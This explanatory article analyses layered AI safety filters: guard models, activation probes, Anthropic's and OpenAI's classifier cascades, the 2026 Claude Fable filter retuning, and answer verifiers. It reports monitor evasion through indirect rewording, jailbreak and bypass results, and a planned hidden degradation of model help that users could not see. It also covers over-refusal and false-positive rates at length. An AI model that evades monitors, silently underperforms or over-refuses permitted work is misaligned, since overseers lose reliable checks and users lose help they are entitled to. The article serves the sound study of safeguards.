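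This share shows whether the guard or the model refused, not how much harm the guard prevented. In another test, which presented harmful requests as images, a guard that could read images and a text-only guard appeared similarly safe, with 100 and 91 refusals out of 100. But the model behind the text-only guard made all 91 of those refusals itself. With a more compliant model, attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no guard, about as often with either of two text-only guards, and 2% of the time with the guard that could read images.

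Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, more directly compared monitors that read a model's internal activations with the model's own refusals. They tested 38 monitors across 15 open models. For a fair comparison, they set each threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. One monitor, which read the activations just before the model began its reply, caught 44% of reworded harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%.

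This gain is less useful than it looks because the monitor's scores largely followed the model's own decision. On prompts that one model refused and another answered, each monitor's scores tended to match the decision of the model whose activations it was reading. Some of the gain also came from Mishra and colleagues counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies that this method counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Monitors that were mostly independent of the model's decision caught no more than its refusals did on the full mix of prompts. Llama Guard 3, which other researchers had trained separately, caught 40%.

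Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a likely reason for the overlap. Karne rewrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same aim. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. The seven monitors also reacted to bluntness. When set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, their catch rate for indirect requests that the model refused was 1.1 to 6.4 times their rate for those it answered.

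Fifteen of the 21 pairs of monitors missed requests together more often than they would if their misses were independent. Karne looked at 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. The best single monitor missed 153 of them, and all seven together missed 184 when their combined false-positive rate was held to the same 1%. Meeting that limit together required stricter thresholds for flagging requests, and the monitors caught too few of one another's misses to make up for this.

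Retraining worked better. Karne trained one guard model on both harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of bluntness, so that wording alone no longer indicated whether a request was harmful. The guard's recall on indirect harmful requests that the model would answer rose from 24% to 89%. However, its false alarm rate on harmless questions with violent-sounding words, such as how to kill a computer process, rose from 0.4% to 9%. Adding harmless examples of that kind and a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text reduced the rate to about 5%.

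## How do staged classifiers cut false refusals and cost?

Screening every request means refusing some harmless users and using computing power on conversations that are nearly all innocent. Anthropic has published figures on both problems for successive versions of one safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, and they show fairly well which design changes help.

The safeguard is meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help its safety training should prevent. Anthropic is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, methods that work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. Building a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with most of them.

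### From written rules to classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to block and which to allow. The rules for chemical weapons block content about producing and purifying restricted agents. They allow content about high-school chemistry, common medicines and, for contrast, making a sandwich.

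A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers on each topic. Anthropic multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. It trains the classifiers on the results and on ordinary harmless conversations. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new data instead of collecting examples by hand.

The list of permitted topics also helps the classifiers catch attacks. Adding the synthetic harmless examples to the training data improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that better distinguishes school chemistry from weapons chemistry can use a lower threshold without refusing more students.

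The finished system has an input classifier and an output classifier. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier updates its score for whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, but part of a harmful answer may appear before the system stops it. This happened in 1.17% of about 10,000 test attacks.

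Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added, using a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack the system. These prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

### The price of the 2025 system

About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to break an early prototype, and none of their submissions got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One seemed to, but only because a software error let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have used it.

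For the next version, Sharma and colleagues lengthened the list of permitted topics and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They also reset the two thresholds together, looking for the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping the whole system's false positives within set limits. In automated tests, the new classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

On 5,000 ordinary Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations. The rise was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's announcement of the system. At that rate, a million requests would result in about 3,800 extra refusals.

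These refusals were more common on some kinds of questions than others. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions, in addition to the 3.6% that the model refused. On a set of very hard chemistry exam questions, their false-positive rate was 26%. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors, which suggests that some of the smaller ones' errors came from limited knowledge of chemistry.

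The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They have to process the whole conversation again, and in a sample of Claude.ai traffic the average input was about 19,300 tokens, while the average answer was about 600.

### Judging the answer together with the request

The output classifier in the 2025 design received only the answer, so an attacker could make the answer look innocent when read without the request. Better training could not easily fix this weakness. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the request and then keeps scoring the answer in the context of that request.

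To compare the designs, the researchers offered rewards for attacks on each one. As a baseline, they rebuilt the older design with newer components and called it the "last-generation" system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the last-generation system (0.019 per thousand) and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier (0.009 per thousand).

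Refusals on live traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.038%. Cost rose by half because a larger model now had to process the answers too.

### A cheap first stage

The developers next turned the exchange classifier into a cascade. A model about a third the size of the main classifier screens every exchange and sends about 10% of them on for a second check. Because its flags don't directly cause refusals, the developers could set its threshold low enough to catch nearly all the attacks in their collection without refusing many harmless users.

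The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which reduced the cost threefold even without cascading. The refusal rate barely changed, at 0.036%. The vulnerability rate also barely changed, at five in 569,000 queries, so there was no visible loss of protection. However, expert testers working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks against this version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

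The small first-stage model was meant to be cheap, but it accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost. For every ten exchanges, it runs ten times at a third of the large model's price, while the large model runs once. Making the second stage more efficient would therefore save little, and a big further saving required a first stage that cost almost nothing.

### Reusing the model's own activations

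A probe adds little computation because it uses activations that the guarded model already computes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training the probe is hard because each training label covers a whole exchange. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns dangerous. If training treated every token alike, the probe would learn to give the opening a higher harm score too. Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so it could rate the opening as harmless without much penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, because otherwise a single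 odd token could block an entire answer.

On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the large second-stage one. It flagged harmless scientific requests more often. That would be a serious drawback if its flags led directly to refusals, but in the first stage of a cascade they mostly lead to extra checks.

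### Why a probe adds more than another classifier

The last change averaged the probe's score with the separate classifier's whenever an exchange reached the second stage. In tests on stored attacks, this pair let fewer through than either did alone. It also beat a pair of the small and large separate classifiers, which costs more to run.

Cunningham and colleagues explain this by comparing how the detectors ranked the same attacks. The large classifier's ranking correlated less with the probe's than with the small classifier's. Both classifiers are separate language models that process only the text, so wording that makes an attack look innocent to one will probably do the same to the other. The probe was trained on the same exchanges but uses the guarded model's internal activity, so it is more likely to give a high score to an attack that the large classifier underrates, which makes averaging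 their scores more useful.

Mishra and colleagues found that activation monitors largely follow the model's own refusals, so the probe might have flagged only attacks that would have failed anyway. The scoring in this test accounts for that by counting an attack as a success only if the model's answer was harmful and no flag stopped it, so flagging a refusal did not improve the probe's score. The gain may still be slightly overstated, because Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, although equal weights did nearly as well.

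### What the 40-fold saving is measured against

The final system runs the probe on all traffic, sends about 5.5% of it to the second stage, and decides those cases with the averaged score. The table compares this system with the earlier designs. The last row shows the combined effect of the probe and the averaging, because Cunningham and colleagues tested them separately only on stored attacks.

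| System | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Probe first, then averaged scores | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 |

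The 40-fold reduction in cost is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the last-generation system and about eightfold relative to the cascade. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The 0.05% is the share of traffic that the system flagged during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but that figure measured the rise in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, with classifiers trained on chemical-weapons rules. The last-generation system in the table also had rules for biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. Compared with that system, refusals fell by about a third, from 730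 to 500 per million requests. They were slightly higher than with the cascade, so the probe mainly reduced cost.

Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, so it includes any harmful requests that the system correctly refused. The false-positive rate must be somewhat lower, but calculating it requires knowing how many of the refusals were correct.

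The security figures rest on very few events. If the final system were as weak as the last-generation one, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The rewards, some of the questions and the guarded models also changed between rounds. The results favour the newer designs, since all three had lower vulnerability rates than the old one, but they can't establish that the final system is safer than the cascade. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours.

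### OpenAI's filter by topic

OpenAI's two-tier monitor, an earlier form of the one around Astra, first sorts conversations by topic, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (August 2025) gives test results for each tier.

| Tier | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Tell biology from other subjects | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Tell dangerous biology from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

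Low precision does less harm at the first tier than at the second. About a quarter of the conversations that the topic classifier passes on are not about biology, which wastes some computing but need not affect users. When the reasoning monitor wrongly flags a conversation, a user loses a legitimate answer. OpenAI deliberately accepted this by choosing high recall, and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses. Dangerous biology is presumably much rarer in live traffic than in the test set, so an even larger share of the monitor's flags would be wrong there.

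The two tiers together would catch about 80% of dangerous conversations if both recall figures applied to the same dangerous conversations and the tiers missed independently. This estimate is a poor guide to real performance because the first figure covers all biology conversations, and dangerous ones may be easier or harder than average to recognise as biology. The second figure comes from a deliberately hard set that includes jailbreaks an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

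Testers on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to jailbreak the combined system and submitted 277 reports of successful jailbreaks. OpenAI examined 60 examples and concluded that its monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading mistakes. In a separate campaign, nineteen people with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three contained information of practical use for a weapon, and OpenAI says its monitor would have stopped all three. The safety group FAR.AI found a possible way past every layer, but the method made the model's answers much worse.

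OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) extends the design to cybersecurity but gives no recall figures for the monitor. OpenAI previously moved users with suspicious cybersecurity activity to a weaker model. It now blocks individual messages in some settings, so a mistaken flag in those settings affects less of a person's work.

A reasoning monitor is slow because it writes out its reasoning before it decides. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guard model to decide without writing out its reasoning first. It ran about 19 times faster than the model it learned from, with similar accuracy.

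### When a second check adds little

A second stage isn't always worth adding. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. They used it as a guardrail around a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tried 720 prompts labeled harmful and 250 harmless ones, many of which contain alarming words.

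Their simplest filter blocked any prompt that Jev scored at 0.50 or more. Their staged version blocked prompts only at 0.90 or more and passed those below 0.30 directly. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer, which was blocked if Jev scored it at 0.50 or more. The table also shows two other thresholds for the simple filter.

| Filter | Harmful prompts answered, of 720 | Harmless prompts refused, of 250 | Answers reviewed |
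|---|---|---|---|
| None | 527 | 3 | 0 |
| Block prompts at 0.50 | 17 | 27 | 0 |
| Block prompts at 0.765 | 33 | 10 | 0 |
| Block prompts at 0.90 | 47 | 4 | 0 |
| Block at 0.90 and review answers from 0.30 | 40 | 10 | 79 |

The staged version refused 17 fewer harmless prompts than the simple filter because it raised the blocking threshold to 0.90. One prompt it no longer refused was "What is suicide?" The question scored 0.59, enough for the simple filter to block it, but the answer scored only 0.03. The review of answers could only block more responses, and it blocked 13, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. One of the six harmless prompts was about staging a massacre for a television show. The question scored 0.41, so the simple filter would have let it through, but the answer scored 0.64.

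A simple filter with a threshold of 0.765 refused as many harmless prompts as the staged version and answered fewer harmful ones, without any reviews. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari retuned all three of the staged version's thresholds, it did slightly better than the simple filter, answering about 28 harmful prompts while still refusing ten harmless ones. But they had tuned and tested on the same prompts. When they tuned both designs on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, the two designs had identical results, and the best staged version used no review.

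The counts are small, and an answer to a harmful prompt isn't always harmful. In a manual check of 40 such answers from the unfiltered model, six were safe. Still, two features of the design may explain why the review helped so little. Jev received the answer without the question, the arrangement Anthropic abandoned. The same model also ran both checks, so a harmless subject that looked dangerous in the prompt could easily look dangerous again in the answer. A question about choking an opponent in judo scored 0.88, and its answer scored 0.80.

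## What happened when Anthropic retuned the filters on a public model?

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic changed the filters on its Claude Fable models at least five times and published figures for most of the changes. By the end, harmless users triggered the filters much less often. It is harder to tell how much of that drop came from more accurate filters and how much came from blocking fewer kinds of request.

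On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while only a small group of vetted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer filters. Staged classifiers screened Fable 5's traffic for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and users received a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, developers who connected their own software to the model got a refusal with a reason, unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

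Anthropic's early data, which Fortune (2026) reported, showed at least 95% of sessions running entirely on Fable.

### Who ran into the filters

An average over all sessions is a poor guide to any one user's experience. Suppose that 3% of sessions are about biology and the filter flags all of them, along with 1% of the rest. It then flags about 4% of sessions overall, but it flags a biologist every time and everyone else once in a hundred sessions. The real launch was similar. Anthropic later explained that it had intentionally released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

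Some of the flagged requests were basic. The day after launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was moved to the weaker model, as Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* recounts. Within days, the same question got a normal answer. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response and basic forensics.

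Independent testers found much higher rates than 5% on scientific and technical material. The newsletter The Batch collected their figures in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

| What the filters screened | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| All user sessions (Anthropic's figure) | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | about 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions | 9% of questions |
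| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks | about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

Anthropic blocked so much because a model that can stand in for a specialist on a defensive project might also do so for someone building a weapon. In one of its tests, two-person teams of a biologist and a language-model expert used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. They finished in 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three teams that had one. Anthropic's alternative was to withhold the model from everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology, for weeks or months while it refined the filter.

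### The limit that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a different kind of restriction, on requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing the chips or building the software used to train them. Anthropic planned to make the model less effective at this work without telling the user. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduced Anthropic's original wording, which gave as examples altering the prompt, adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations to push its behaviour in one direction, and retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

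Anthropic said it worried that Claude could speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but those terms would not stop the people most willing to break them.

Critics objected mostly to the secrecy. Some told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what it is asked or notify the user that it won't. Others worried that academics could no longer benchmark the model properly or rely on it for public-interest research. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the plan "shockingly hostile".

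Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, a day after the launch. It said requests of this kind would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target and very few false positives. This implied that a visible filter built quickly would flag more harmless requests until Anthropic had refined it. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of restriction entirely.

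Anthropic is right that an attacker who sees each block can keep rewording the request until one version gets through, so a visible filter needs to cover nearby wordings too. But a hidden false positive does more harm than a visible one. A researcher who receives quietly weakened code can't tell the filter's mistake from the model's, so she has no reason to rephrase the question or try another product. She also can't report the mistake, so Anthropic loses a way to find it. A low false-positive rate is therefore a weaker argument for a hidden filter than for a visible one.

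In November, Anthropic tried a different method for the same problem. While training Fable 5.2, it limited the model's gains in some skills that could accelerate AI development, such as improving the design of language models, and said so publicly. This method doesn't rely on a classifier to detect a user's intent, but it affects everyone who wants to use those skills.

### What evaluators could not measure

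The filters also made Fable 5 hard to test. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to see which model had done the work. Testers who connected to Fable 5 directly got refusals. They could count each refusal as a failure or have Opus answer instead, and this choice could change a score greatly.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured Fable 5's accuracy at 93.18% with the fallback to Opus on and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Fable 5 would rank second with the higher score and 94th with the lower. The gap implies that Opus correctly answered about 38% of the questions after a refusal, so the filters stopped at least that share. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many subjects, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to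 74.92%.

Agents' Last Exam reported separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, where the pass rate was 22.8%, and those that Opus took over, where it was 17.6%. These were different tasks, so the fallback may not account for the whole gap. The combined pass rate of 22.0% put Fable 5 behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 24.0%, but the two were only a point apart on tasks where the filters did not intervene.

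The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests because it objected to another safeguard. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days.

The Batch pointed out that removing the filters for testers wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the score would apply to a model the public can't use. Testing with the filters on measures the real product, but the score is valid only until Anthropic retunes the filters.

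### A tighter filter and a wide safety margin

The next change made the filters stricter. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone.

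Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company warned that this classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

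Anthropic considered the bypass minor because it let through only requests in the filter's safety margin, which are probably harmless but which the filter blocks on purpose. It later set out four classes of cybersecurity request and how Fable 5's filter should treat each one.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
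| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security patches | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The margin catches some dangerous requests that the classifier misclassifies as mild. It also makes attacks harder, because a trick that makes a request look slightly safer may unlock only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted that this would block many more harmless requests.

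A wide margin also makes false positives hard to define. An analyst looking for ordinary weaknesses in her own company's code would consider a block a mistake, but the filter may be working as Anthropic intended. Anthropic can therefore reduce what she considers false positives either by training a better classifier or by deciding to allow that kind of work.

### The August biology update

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. To make it, Anthropic rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution, describing harmless uses in more detail. It then asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

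People asking about lab results, symptoms or school biology benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design still triggered the fallback to another model, which by then was the newer Opus 5. Drug researchers were therefore not much better off than in June.

The size of the fall gives a rough idea of how broad the launch filter was. If people asked the same questions before and after the update, and the new classifier still caught everything Anthropic wanted to catch, then at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were for requests the company now considers acceptable. By Anthropic's new standard, the old filter's precision was at most 15%.

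Anthropic describes the new classifier as better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. Its diagram of the update also shows the boundary moving closer to the dangerous requests, which leaves a smaller margin but permits more of the harmless ones. Both changes probably contributed to the improvement. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it published no miss rates for the old and new versions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

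### What the later percentages measure

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 in November, each with further reductions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* gives the November figures.

| Change | What Anthropic counted | Reduction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, Fable 5 | Biology-related fallbacks across its products | about 85% | Safeguards at launch |
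| September, Fable 5.1 | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | about 60% | Earlier Fable 5 safeguards |
| November, Fable 5.2 | All blocks in early testing on three products | about 55% | Fable 5.1 |

The November total combines falls of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks and about 40% in biology blocks. If other kinds of block were rare, cybersecurity must have accounted for about three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1.

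The falls of 85% and 40% shouldn't be combined to conclude that 9% of the original biology blocks remained, because each percentage applies to its own model, period and mix of users. Users also respond to the filters. A biologist who gave up in June might come back in October with harder questions, which would add blocks even if the filter had improved.

The meaning of the 85% figure changed as it was repeated. In August, it referred to all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology, but made clear that the comparison was still with the June launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* then listed it among the improvements in the September release, so a reader could easily mistake it for a second cut of 85%.

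The September figure for cybersecurity is also hard to interpret because Anthropic now allowed Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which it had previously restricted. Suppose that 50 of every 100 blocks had been for such searches, 30 for harmless debugging and 20 for writing exploits. Permitting the searches would remove 50 blocks even if the classifier were no more accurate. A better classifier that halved the mistakes on debugging would remove another 15. Blocks would fall by 65%, but less than a quarter of that reduction would come from greater accuracy.

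Some evidence suggests that accuracy did improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model blocked much less purely defensive programming than Fable 5 had. This work, such as fixing known vulnerabilities, was never meant to be blocked. In a separate test, Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples. The model also resisted an automated attacker about as well as its predecessor, although the attacker could call the model up to 400 times per attempt and return to an earlier point whenever a filter stopped it. A near-perfect score on the harmful examples can't rule out a small loss on harder ones, but these results are better evidence than the 60% figure. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, and Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive work than Opus 5.

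Anthropic said that Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as before. Robustness here means resistance to deliberate attempts to get around the filter. A filter can remain just as robust and still miss more undisguised harmful requests, so this statement is no substitute for a miss rate either.

### Alternatives to refusing

A false flag does less harm when it triggers a fallback to a weaker model instead of a refusal. In the running example from earlier sections, a filter was worth using only if a miss did at least 111 times as much harm as a false flag. If the weaker model's answer does a fifth of the harm of a refusal, and the fallback prevents as much misuse, the filter becomes worthwhile once a miss does about 22 times as much harm as a refusal. Anthropic could therefore justify a wider margin with the fallback than with outright refusals.

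The fallback is still a serious drawback for someone who chose Fable because Opus could not do the job. The weaker model must also be safe enough to answer. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does, because its classifiers consistently send such tasks to Opus. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because they disliked the interventions.

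For GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI used another approach, which it calls safe-completion training. It had trained earlier models to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. It trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, so the model can explain in general terms how a pathogen spreads but leave out laboratory instructions. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, this made the model safer and more helpful, especially on dual-use questions.

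The student with a general question gets a full answer from the strongest model, which a fallback can't offer, but a professional who needs the missing details still doesn't get them. If the model leaves out details without telling the user, the answer raises the same objection as Anthropic's hidden limit. The safeguard also depends on the model correctly identifying what is dangerous, so a misleading prompt can defeat it. OpenAI kept separate monitors around GPT-5 for biology.

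Verified access deals with a problem that neither method can solve. A penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request. Anthropic points out that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with whose authorisation, and a classifier can't reliably determine either from the text. Anthropic therefore runs separate programmes for security professionals and life scientists, and gives vetted applicants more permissive filters. A biologist accepted into the life-sciences programme can use Mythos 5.1 for professional research, while the filters for other subjects stay on.

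This helps only the people whom Anthropic accepts. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations, and the life-sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. Anthropic planned to extend access to other countries and more scientists, and had expanded both programmes by November. Until Anthropic accepts their application, a toxicologist with a legitimate question gets the same weaker model as someone with a dangerous question.

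## Can checking layers make answers more accurate?

A filter can look for mistakes instead of harm. A coding assistant may run tests on a program before showing it to the user, and a second language model may mark the first model's answer to a maths problem. A layer that accepts or rejects an answer based on whether it judges the answer correct is called a verifier. Wrong answers, unlike dangerous requests, are often common. When a verifier rejects an answer, the system can ask the model to try again.

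### The accuracy of accepted answers

Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The accuracy of the accepted answers follows the precision formula for harm filters, with right answers in place of harmful requests and acceptance in place of a flag:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a model gets a hard problem right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts the 20 right ones and 8 of the 80 wrong ones, so 71% of accepted answers are right.

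Retrying after each rejection makes it more likely that some answer passes, but a passing answer is no more likely to be right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact formula for independent attempts at one problem. If the verifier accepts a share s of all answers, the chance of returning a right answer within N attempts is the accuracy of accepted answers multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N. Here s is 28% and the accuracy of accepted answers is 71%, so the chance rises from 20% with one attempt to 58% with five and 69% with ten, but never exceeds 71%. The chance of returning a wrong answer also rises, from 8% with one attempt to 27.5% with ten.

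A second verifier can raise this limit, depending on how much its errors overlap with the first one's. The table shows the results for the same 100 answers when every verifier has to accept an answer.

| Verifiers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| One | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| Two, independent errors | 20 | 0.8 | 96% |
| Two, error correlation of 0.5 | 20 | 4.4 | 82% |
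| Two that err on the same answers | 20 | 8 | 71% |

Real verifiers also reject right answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a standard grading script for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The script looks for the words "The answer is" and marks many correct answers wrong because they are worded differently. If the verifier in the earlier example accepted only half of the right answers, the limit would fall from 71% to 56%.

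Such rejections do the most damage when the model has only one attempt. Iyengar studied an agent that had one attempt to fix each real software fault. It fixed 32.5% of the faults with no verifier, but only 25.1% when the system withheld every fix that a language-model verifier scored below 0.5, because the verifier rejected nearly a quarter of the correct fixes.

### Weak tests and repeated attempts

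Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first set out this limit on repeated attempts. They tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set to check whether passing programs were correct. One problem was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

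Passing programs were more often wrong if a weaker model had written them. For some models, even the passing programs were less accurate than GPT-4o's first attempts, so these models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy with any number of attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues also weighed the harm of a wrong program against the benefit of a right one. When the harm was four times the benefit, all four models in this test did best with five attempts or fewer, even if attempts were free. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. Models solve the easy problems in their first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where an answer that passes is less likely to be right. If the model in the example had a 1% chance of solving a problem instead of 20%, only 9% of its accepted answers would be right.

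The share of wrong answers that pass also depends on which model wrote them. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. This fits the earlier result, because weak models write many more wrong programs. If a model is right 5% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 78% of its passing programs are right. If a stronger model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its passing programs are right.

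In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when language models did the checking. Across 12 benchmarks, stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect. Checking can therefore help a weaker model catch up with a somewhat stronger one. When GPT-4o checked the answers of two Gemma models, the gap between them shrank by about three-quarters. The pattern also means that a developer who upgrades the model being checked needs to measure the verifier again.

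### Verifiers that share the model's mistakes

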